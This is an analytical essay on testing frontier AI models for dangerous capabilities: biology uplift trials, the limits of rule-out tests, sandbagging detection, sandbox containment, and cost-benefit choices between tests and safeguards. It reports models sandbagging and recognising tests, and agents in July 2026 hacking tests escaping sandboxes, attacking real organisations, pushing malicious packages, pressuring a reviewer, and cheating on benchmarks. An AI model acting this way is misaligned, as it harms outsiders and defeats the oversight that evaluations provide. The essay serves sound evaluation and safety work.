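The developer in the opening example had two weeks for its biology study. The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took eight weeks of laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

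The participants worked on five tasks that together served as a proxy for reverse genetics, which means building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a common laboratory virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals, such as keeping a batch of human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions. They had to work out the method and pick the materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

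The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance as completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the group with models would occur about three times in four.

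The group with models had one fewer success than the other group, and two more would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with models greatly reducing beginners' chances of success or more than doubling them.

Results on the individual tasks suggest some benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Assembling DNA was an exception. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and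 slightly fewer people with models finished that task.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 beginners could do such a task without help, about 28 could do it with a model, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. They put the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%. They chose this method after seeing the main outcome, so the result deserves less weight than one from a plan fixed in advance.

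The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main outcome does not show that the models gave no uplift. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the core tasks. Experts and professional forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, which is why the trial was so unlikely to detect an effect of that size.

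The trial also tested old models. When it began in June 2025, the participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 came in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, especially with extra tools built around them. They also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, two hard parts of a real project.

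The participants may not have got the most out of their models. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more heavily didn't do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. This level of elicitation was realistic in 2025 for a threat model about beginners acting alone with a few hours of training, but too low for one about someone who spends months learning to work with a model.

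Models were already beating experts on some written biology tests when they gave these beginners, at best, a modest advantage. The clearest lesson is that a developer can't conclude from a new model's correct answers to hard virology questions that the model would help beginners much. The developer can't rule that out either, because nobody has publicly repeated the trial with a model as capable as today's.

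### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts they gave it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their main argument on this difference in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best way to use the model. Someone else might succeed later by retraining it, writing better software around it, or teaching it a missing skill through examples in the prompt. Barnett and Thiergart cite the buffer-overflow case as evidence.

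OpenAI partly agrees, since its framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a policy that requires safeguards only above a threshold needs some way to establish that a model is below it, which a lower bound can't do.

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a rule-out test only needs to find everything the relevant attacker could get a model to do. They accept this in principle for misuse by people, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. A developer's testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, retrain it on harmful tasks and consult experts, none of which a beginner with a subscription can do. If a skilled team spends several hundred hours with these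 advantages and still can't get useful help from the model, a beginner with public tools will probably fail too.

The reply holds only if the developer keeps the weights unpublished and secure, because anyone who has them can retrain the model as the testers did. The attacker also has to be less skilled than the testers, which is plausible for most criminals but not for a state with its own specialists and classified knowledge. Even then, one team of testers may miss an approach that one of a thousand attackers finds. The testers also stop after a few weeks, while people keep finding new techniques for as long as the model is available. The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a margin for future techniques or giving the result an expiry date.

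I would put the resulting claim in a limited form.

A developer can use evidence to defend the claim that "beginners using public tools can't complete this task with the model, and we will test again in six months," but not the broader claim that "the model can't do this task."

A failed attempt in a test is much weaker evidence when the attacker is the model itself. Testers may be better than a criminal at getting results out of a model, but they aren't necessarily better at it than the model is. A misaligned model might use abilities that no tester brought out. The developer therefore has more reason to rely on restricted permissions and monitoring against this threat.

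Barnett and Thiergart also question whether tests can give early warning. Many developers look for precursor abilities, easier skills that they expect a model to show before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and expects six months to pass between the precursor and the dangerous ability. If the real gap is two months, both could appear between tests. They could also appear together if they share a cause, such as a new training method or a better way of using existing models. GPT-4 Turbo's score in the buffer-overflow tests rose from almost nothing to perfect without any change to the model.

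This argument shows that the warning could fail, but Barnett and Thiergart don't measure how often it does. Precursor tests are still worth running because they take few resources and a positive result is useful, but the absence of a precursor doesn't justify skipping the next test.

As models approach a threshold, a rule-out test often stops giving a clear answer, and the developer is left in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". OpenAI was in this position when its preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's hacking ability before deploying it.

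### Models that underperform or recognise a test

So far the testers' skill has been the main limit on what a test reveals. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would add another, because the model can score low even when the testers do everything right. There is fairly strong evidence that models can sandbag when asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular score on a general-knowledge test. Models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were the most prone to sandbagging.

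Detecting sandbagging is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models and a second team try to find the sandbaggers among them. Two models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviours meant to cause confusion. After 160 hours of reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three of the other models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

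More encouragingly, the same study found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The training didn't always identify the sandbaggers, because it sometimes improved the honest models too. But a developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is doesn't need to know why it scored badly. It can train every model on a few correct answers before the test and use the higher score.

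This works only if the testers have correct answers to train the model on. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks didn't help, and Barnett and Thiergart had already pointed out that nobody can provide examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Taylor and colleagues had also trained the sandbagging models to underperform, starting from a single older model, so the experiment can't show how often models sandbag without being trained to, or whether the method would work as well on one that did.

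A check that takes fewer resources comes from psychology, where clinicians use it to catch patients who fake memory loss. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows none of the answers should get about 25% right by guessing. They would get 16 or fewer right out of 100 only about one time in 50, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models tended to favour options in certain positions rather than avoid the correct ones. A model that always picks the third option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, so a below-chance check would miss it.

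To sandbag only when it matters, a model would have to recognise that it is in a test, and models are getting better at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions and asked them to identify the tests. A model's score can be read as how often it rates a test as more test-like than a real record, so guessing would give 50%. The weakest models scored 76% and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%. In every family of commercial models they compared, the newest did best.

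Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether they wonder about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it acted covertly more often, and when they introduced such reasoning, it did so less often. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test.

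These findings may not conflict, because the researchers studied different models and situations. They also concern how models tend to behave more than what they can do. A test of whether a model will deceive its users is much less reliable if the model detects that it is being watched, and one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment for this reason. A test of whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program is less affected, because a model that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it detected the test. Even so, a model that recognises a published test may look up the answers online, which would make its score too high. For now, sandbagging on capability tests is mainly a reason to distrust low scores from capable models, especially when a weaker model scores higher.

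### Signs of a weak result

A test result can be misleading even if both the model and the testers do their best. A common case is a saturated test, on which the best models score close to 100%. If one model scores 96% and its successor 97%, the test can no longer show how much more capable the successor is. It can't rule out danger either. A high score shows only that the model can do almost everything on the test, so the developer needs a harder one.

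Another sign is a missing human baseline. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of beginners with language models managed to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be difficult, but so did 55.3% of the people without models. Without the comparison group, the first figure would have looked like alarming evidence of uplift. A baseline can also mislead if the conditions are unfair. If the experts had an hour and no internet access, while the model had unlimited attempts and a search engine, a higher score for the model is weak evidence that it is more capable.

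When a model scores low, testers should read its individual answers, because it may have refused the questions, run out of steps or used a tool that didn't work. Glazunov and Brand found both the missing instruction and the unintended shortcut by looking at what the models had done. Readers can't check for either problem if a report gives only the average score. A report should also describe the tools, the number of attempts and the attacker the testers had in mind.

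The Frontier Model Forum adds two checks on the people who run the tests. Developers can write down the method and scoring rules in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them after an unwelcome result, although new tests often have flaws nobody could have planned for. Developers can also keep the testers separate from the team that built the model.

Finally, the tested model may not be the one people will use. Developers often test an earlier version during training, and according to the Forum, methods for checking that later changes haven't made a model more capable are not yet reliable. If the final version has had more training or has new tools, the developer should at least rerun the automated tests before relying on the earlier result.

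## Running dangerous tests safely

Good elicitation makes a model more dangerous during the test, because testers switch off its refusals and filters and give it tools, a difficult goal and many attempts. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models set up this way had acted against real people or organisations during tests of hacking ability.

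### How a test can cause harm

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself, can change its approach during a test, whereas a conventional program that fails stays the same until a developer changes it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, argues that this turns the test into a search for any route to the goal, because testers usually set the goal without prescribing the method. If the intended route fails, the agent may try to use the internet, another agent or somebody else's computer.

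Suppose the developer in the hospital example asks a model to reach a protected server on a simulated network, but a set-up mistake has made the server unreachable. A human tester would report the fault, but a persistent model might look for a way in from outside the simulated network. If a real hospital has the same name as the simulated one, the model might attack the real one.

Testers normally run agents in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring a model's behaviour. In a hacking test, the sandbox has to contain a model whose ability to break out is still unknown. A multiple-choice test about viruses is less dangerous to run, because the model has no tools to act on its answers. A trial with human participants carries a different risk, because it may give people access to an unfiltered model, and the researchers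 have to consider what else the participants might ask it.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was internally testing its agents' hacking ability on a benchmark that Paubox (2026) identifies as ExploitGym. According to The Indian Express, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model, and OpenAI had given them broader capabilities than usual for the test. They exploited weaknesses in the test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents were involved. They were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

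OpenAI said in July that the agents had retrieved answers to the benchmark. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents were looking for a way around the tasks, so a high score would have been poor evidence that they could solve them.

Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner. The testers gave each model a fictional scenario, asked it to retrieve secret information from a target machine, and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of past tests, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that the first search had missed.

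In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

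AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks that the Institute was comparing. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker, and it turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing changes. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

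Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares of runs, 21% and 3%, can't be treated as general rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

The three organisations made different mistakes. OpenAI's sandbox had weaknesses that its agents could exploit. The partner that built Anthropic's tests left open a connection that everyone believed was closed, and OpenAI reports the same kind of error in tests of its own models by Irregular, an outside testing company. AISI had judged in earlier years that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox. In Anthropic's tests, someone could have found the open connection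 by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the model started. Neither measure would have helped AISI, which needed to change what access it allowed.

### How long it took to notice

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July. The alert came from the Institute's general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

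Anthropic took much longer to notice its incidents. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, about seven months later. It then widened its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as the four. AISI has also reviewed its own past tests, scanning about 40,000 records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

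A tester that knows of no incidents may therefore simply not have looked for any. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the British government intends to change the law so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Near misses deserve this attention because, according to AISI, the margin between failure and success in several of its cases was narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

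### Whether testers can rely on the model to hold back

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they believed it. If that fully explained the incidents, the remedy would be to close the connection and tell the models the truth.

Anthropic now thinks this account was too generous. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the PyPI incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless about the consequences and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

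Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The testers had never told any of the models which systems were part of the exercise. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone either, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope.

Testers should therefore state the scope in the prompt and check that the task can be solved within it. Both precautions are easy, and evidence from Opus 4.7 suggests that stating the scope can prevent some attacks. But Mythos 5 kept going despite strong evidence, and some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the sandbox has to work even if the model ignores every instruction.

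### The pauses and what changed

AISI stopped all related tests on the day of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then announced that it was building finer controls on network traffic into its simulated networks. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, where before it was the default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By then it was already publishing results from new hacking tests run in simulation.

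Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" but halted its internal tests only briefly. By 31 August it had resumed both. It now requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It has also added a classifier, a program that looks for signs that a model is trying to escape. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the classifier can block an action, end the task and alert a human reviewer.

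The longer halt for outsiders makes sense as a fix, since one partner had built all the tests in which the incidents occurred. But for some weeks, the people best placed to contradict Anthropic about its unreleased models couldn't run their hacking tests.

OpenAI's pause went beyond testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way of running code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for safer environments, and OpenAI was moving its safety research to them first. The company says the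 new standards have caused significant costs and delays.

A pause in testing makes outsiders safer while it lasts, but the developer learns less about the model. If the developer keeps to its release date, customers get a less-tested model. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, defended AISI by arguing that the Institute exists to find new behaviour of this kind. His argument is sound as long as the test contains the behaviour it finds, which AISI's test didn't. A developer that pauses testing for safety reasons should also delay the release until it has done the tests it missed.

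### Realism against containment

A real attacker has the internet, so a model tested in a sealed network may fail only because it lacks a tool that anyone could download. Testers who want to rule out an ability therefore have good reason to connect the model to the internet. But "internet access" covers several things, and a test rarely needs all of them. The table shows four settings a tester could choose.

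| Setting | What the model has | What the result may miss | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | The tools the testers installed | Attacks that need something the testers left out | Low, if the seal holds |
| Sealed network with a library | Copies of many public tools and documents | Attacks that need recent material or contact with people | Low, if the seal holds |
| Approved sites only | Live access to a short list of sites | Attacks that need anything else online | Moderate, because a site on the list may accept uploads as well as downloads |
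| Open internet | Nearly everything an attacker has online | Little that depends on being online | High |

AISI opened the connection partly so that agents could fetch tools. A library of tools inside the sandbox would have served much of that purpose, but the testers would have had to guess which ones an agent might need.

They can improve the guess by running the test on the sealed network first. Suppose the developer in the hospital example considers a model dangerous if it succeeds in 30% of simulated attacks. If the model succeeds in 45 of 100 sealed runs, opening the internet would add danger without changing the decision. If it succeeds in only ten, the testers should read the records of the 90 failures. Perhaps the model gave up for lack of a tool in five of them. Even if it had succeeded in all five, the total would be 15, well below the threshold. If it gave up for lack of a tool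 in 30, the total could be as high as 40, so the testers should add the missing tools and run the test again. The developer can use this estimate to judge whether the missing connection is likely to matter, but it isn't a strict limit, because a model with the internet might have tried a completely different approach in the other runs.

Open access can also inflate a score by giving the model more places to look for the answers. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

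The main work in containment is building something realistic to attack. In December 2026, AISI described a simulated company network called Zero Energy. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time AISI used it. A developer two weeks from a release doesn't have time to build a network like that, so it needs one ready before the model exists. Lu proposes that organisations share test environments and the evidence that the environments' controls work, so that each new test requires checking only what has changed.

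Zero Energy also shows that a simulation can understate or overstate the risk. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models' new behaviour suggested that they could do more than the test revealed. But the network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a company whose staff were watching its network.

A simulation can reproduce behaviour that testers first saw by accident. In September, AISI tested in a simulation whether GPT-6 Astra would attack the software supply chain without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test put no outsider at risk and, unlike the July incident, let testers compare models.

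Such rates are harder to interpret outside the simulation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the task that had led Mythos 5 to attack real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. On a real network, they might hold back, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

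This limitation matters much less for a capability test, because a success counts whether or not the model believes the network is real. Developers therefore have the least reason to use a live connection when they want to know what a model can do. They have more reason to use one when testing whether a model would hold back, but that doesn't justify exposing strangers to an attack. They can instead make the simulation more convincing and accept that some doubt will remain.

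Lu's design lets testers relax the safeguards inside the sandbox, where they want to see what the model will do, while keeping a second boundary around it in force throughout. If the model breaks out of the sandbox, the testers can watch what it does next. They stop the run if the activity could reach real systems, goes beyond the agreed limits, or becomes too hard to follow.

The second boundary could fail too, and testers can trust software barriers less as models get better at hacking. But the controls don't have to match the model's abilities in everything. Lu points out that a rule blocking the public internet works even if nobody understands the model's plan, and that testers can check the rule independently.

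### Questions to settle before a run

The testers should be able to answer these questions before they start a model with its safeguards off:

- What could the model change in the world, including through any outside site it can reach?
- Has someone tried to get out from inside the test environment since it last changed?
- Does the prompt state which systems are in scope, and can the model finish the task within them?
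- Who will be watching, who may stop the run without asking anyone, and how long would that take?
- What would keep running after the model stopped?
- Would a simulated target or a sealed network answer the same question?

Developers should measure how long it takes to stop a run, starting from the model's first harmful action. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a test that starts in the late afternoon can go on all night. If an alert comes at seven in the evening and nobody reads it until nine the next morning, the model can keep acting for 14 hours. A developer without night staff can run the test during the day, or have the system end the run automatically when an alert comes in.

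Stopping the model may not stop programs it has launched, tasks it has scheduled or work it has handed to another agent. Lu recommends keeping a record of all such work, cancelling it along with the run, and having a separate system confirm that nothing is still active. These steps cannot undo changes to another organisation's computers or recall information that has already left the test environment. So if the answer to the first question includes serious harm to outsiders, a quick way to stop the run is not enough, and the testers should remove the connection or use a different test.

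## Deciding between another test and a safeguard

Even when a developer can run a test safely, it may do better to spend the time on a safeguard. The developer in the opening example would then strengthen the filters instead of running the biology study, even though stronger filters would also hinder honest biologists.

### When a test is worth running

For this decision, a test is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does. A developer that would strengthen its filters whatever the test result should strengthen them straight away. Decision theorists call the average benefit of learning something before choosing the "value of information".

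In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is over the capability threshold. If it is, releasing it without stronger filters leads to an expected loss of 100, in whatever unit the developer uses. If it isn't, there is no loss. The filters themselves cause a loss of 10, including the trouble for honest customers, but they prevent 90% of the loss from releasing a model that is over the threshold.

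If the developer releases the model without the filters, the expected loss is 30% of 100, or 30. With the filters, the developer loses 10 for certain and has a 30% chance of losing another 10, so the expected loss is 13. The filters are therefore the better choice if the developer runs no test.

Now suppose the developer could run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. In 100 such cases, 30 models are dangerous and 70 are safe. The test flags 24 of the dangerous models and seven of the safe ones. Putting filters on these 31 models costs 310, and the 24 dangerous ones still cause a loss of 240. The test clears the other 69, including six dangerous models that are released without filters and cause a loss of 600. The total is 1,150, or 11.5 per model, compared with 13 without the test, so the test is worth 1.5 per model. If the staff time and the delay to the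 release cost more than that, the developer should skip the test.

A test that catches only 60% of dangerous models has no value here, because the developer should use the filters even on models that pass. The test clears 75 models, 12 of which are dangerous. Releasing those 75 without filters would lead to a loss of 1,200, while using the filters on all of them would reduce the loss to 870. The developer therefore has no reason to wait for a test result before using the filters.

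The same reasoning gives a general rule:

**Use the safeguard if the chance of danger is greater than: cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss without it × share of the loss it removes)**

In the example, the break-even chance is 10 ÷ (100 × 0.9), or about 11%. After the better test clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 8.7%, and the developer can leave the filters off. After the weaker test clears it, the chance falls only to 16%, which is still above break-even. The developer doesn't have to know whether the original chance was 30% or 60%, only that it was well above 11%.

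The cost of the safeguard matters as much as the quality of the test. The table gives the expected total for three safeguard costs, assuming the safeguard always removes 90% of the loss. For example, a safeguard that limits the model to a few vetted customers might cost 40.

| Plan | Safeguard costs 2 | Safeguard costs 10 | Safeguard costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 30 | 30 | 30 |
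| Use the safeguard without testing | 5 | 13 | 43 |
| Follow a test that catches 60% | 14.3 | 16.3 | 23.8 |
| Follow a test that catches 80% | 9.0 | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Follow a perfect test | 3.6 | 6 | 15 |

If the safeguard costs 2, the better test is also worth nothing, because using the safeguard on every model costs only 5. If the safeguard costs 40, the developer would release the model without it unless a test showed danger, and the better test is worth 9.2. A developer should therefore use low-cost safeguards by default and save testing time for high-cost decisions, such as whether to delay a release.

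The size of the loss has a similar effect. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even chance for a safeguard that costs 10 would be about 0.1%. A test would have to miss fewer than one in 400 dangerous models to lower the chance of danger from 30% to that level. No test of biology or hacking is known to be that good. For the worst harms, a developer that can't show its model is safe will nearly always do better to use a cheap safeguard than to keep testing.

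This argument can go too far, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any model. If the developer adds a cheap filter for each imagined catastrophe, the filters together may cost a lot and block a good deal of legitimate work. The developer still needs the threat model to show that the chance of the catastrophe is more than trivial.

A slow test can also be useful if it finishes after the release. If the filters cost 10 a year and the better test takes six months, the developer can start with the filters on and remove them halfway through the year if the model passes. The developer then gets half of the test's value, or 0.75. This works only for a safeguard that the developer can switch on and off. A company that publishes a model's weights can't add a filter later, so it has to finish its tests before publishing them.

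### Safeguards adopted before a verdict

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The policy required these safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed them but could not rule it out.

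Anthropic based this decision partly on a small uplift trial, described in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an uplift of five times or more a significant additional risk.

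Opus 4 was below the lower figure, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out danger. This was reasonable because the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. However, every participant made critical mistakes, which was evidence against the danger.

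In another test, models worked through long virology tasks. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out danger, one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold, and anything in between as a reason for more tests. With five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 55% and about 64%. Both of its scores were in the middle range, but Anthropic released it with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards because its uplift in the trial was only 1.70 times and outside experts found it much less worrying. Anthropic therefore based its "could not rule out" judgement on several tests together, and another company could have drawn the line elsewhere.

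A further test of Opus 4 would have had little value for the release decision. Anthropic reports that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. The company had also begun preparing the safeguards after its previous model, so it had already done much of the work. It expected the new filters to add only moderate computing costs and to block legitimate requests in a narrow range of cases. Anthropic kept testing after the release and said at the time that it could remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

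Anthropic's tests were more useful for deciding whether Opus 4 had reached ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Anthropic concluded from them that the model was still far from that level. If the tests had left this in doubt too, Anthropic would have needed much stronger safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI still treated it as "High" in biology. Earlier OpenAI models had been close to that level, and OpenAI argued that increases that look minor individually can together take a model over the threshold. A developer that compares each model only with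 the previous one could miss this cumulative increase.

ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On questions about failed virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, particularly for graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience. But it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

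A longer study would probably not have settled the matter in time. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues was under way that summer with other models, and its main result was compatible with either answer. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without comprehensive safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A less favourable commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had put the matching security controls in place. Those controls matter because filters on a product do not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

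OpenAI then took the same precaution with GPT-5, again without definitive evidence, and with later models. It still reported four biology tests when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but the results were unlikely to change whether the model got these safeguards. Such tests can also show how close a model is to the "Critical" level, which would call for more safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each with a "canary threshold", a score that serves as a warning. The model had to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, break into web applications consistently, and carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability. Failing any test therefore ruled out that level, but passing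 all three could trigger the safeguards without proving that they were needed.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles. It scored 90% on the web applications, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. OpenAI acknowledged that these networks had no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones.

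Irregular, the outside testing company, got a less alarming result when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex on long, multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of the challenges. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls "High" a "conservative deployment posture". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used firmer language than either company's report. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that this was the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only his post would have thought the tests had settled the question.

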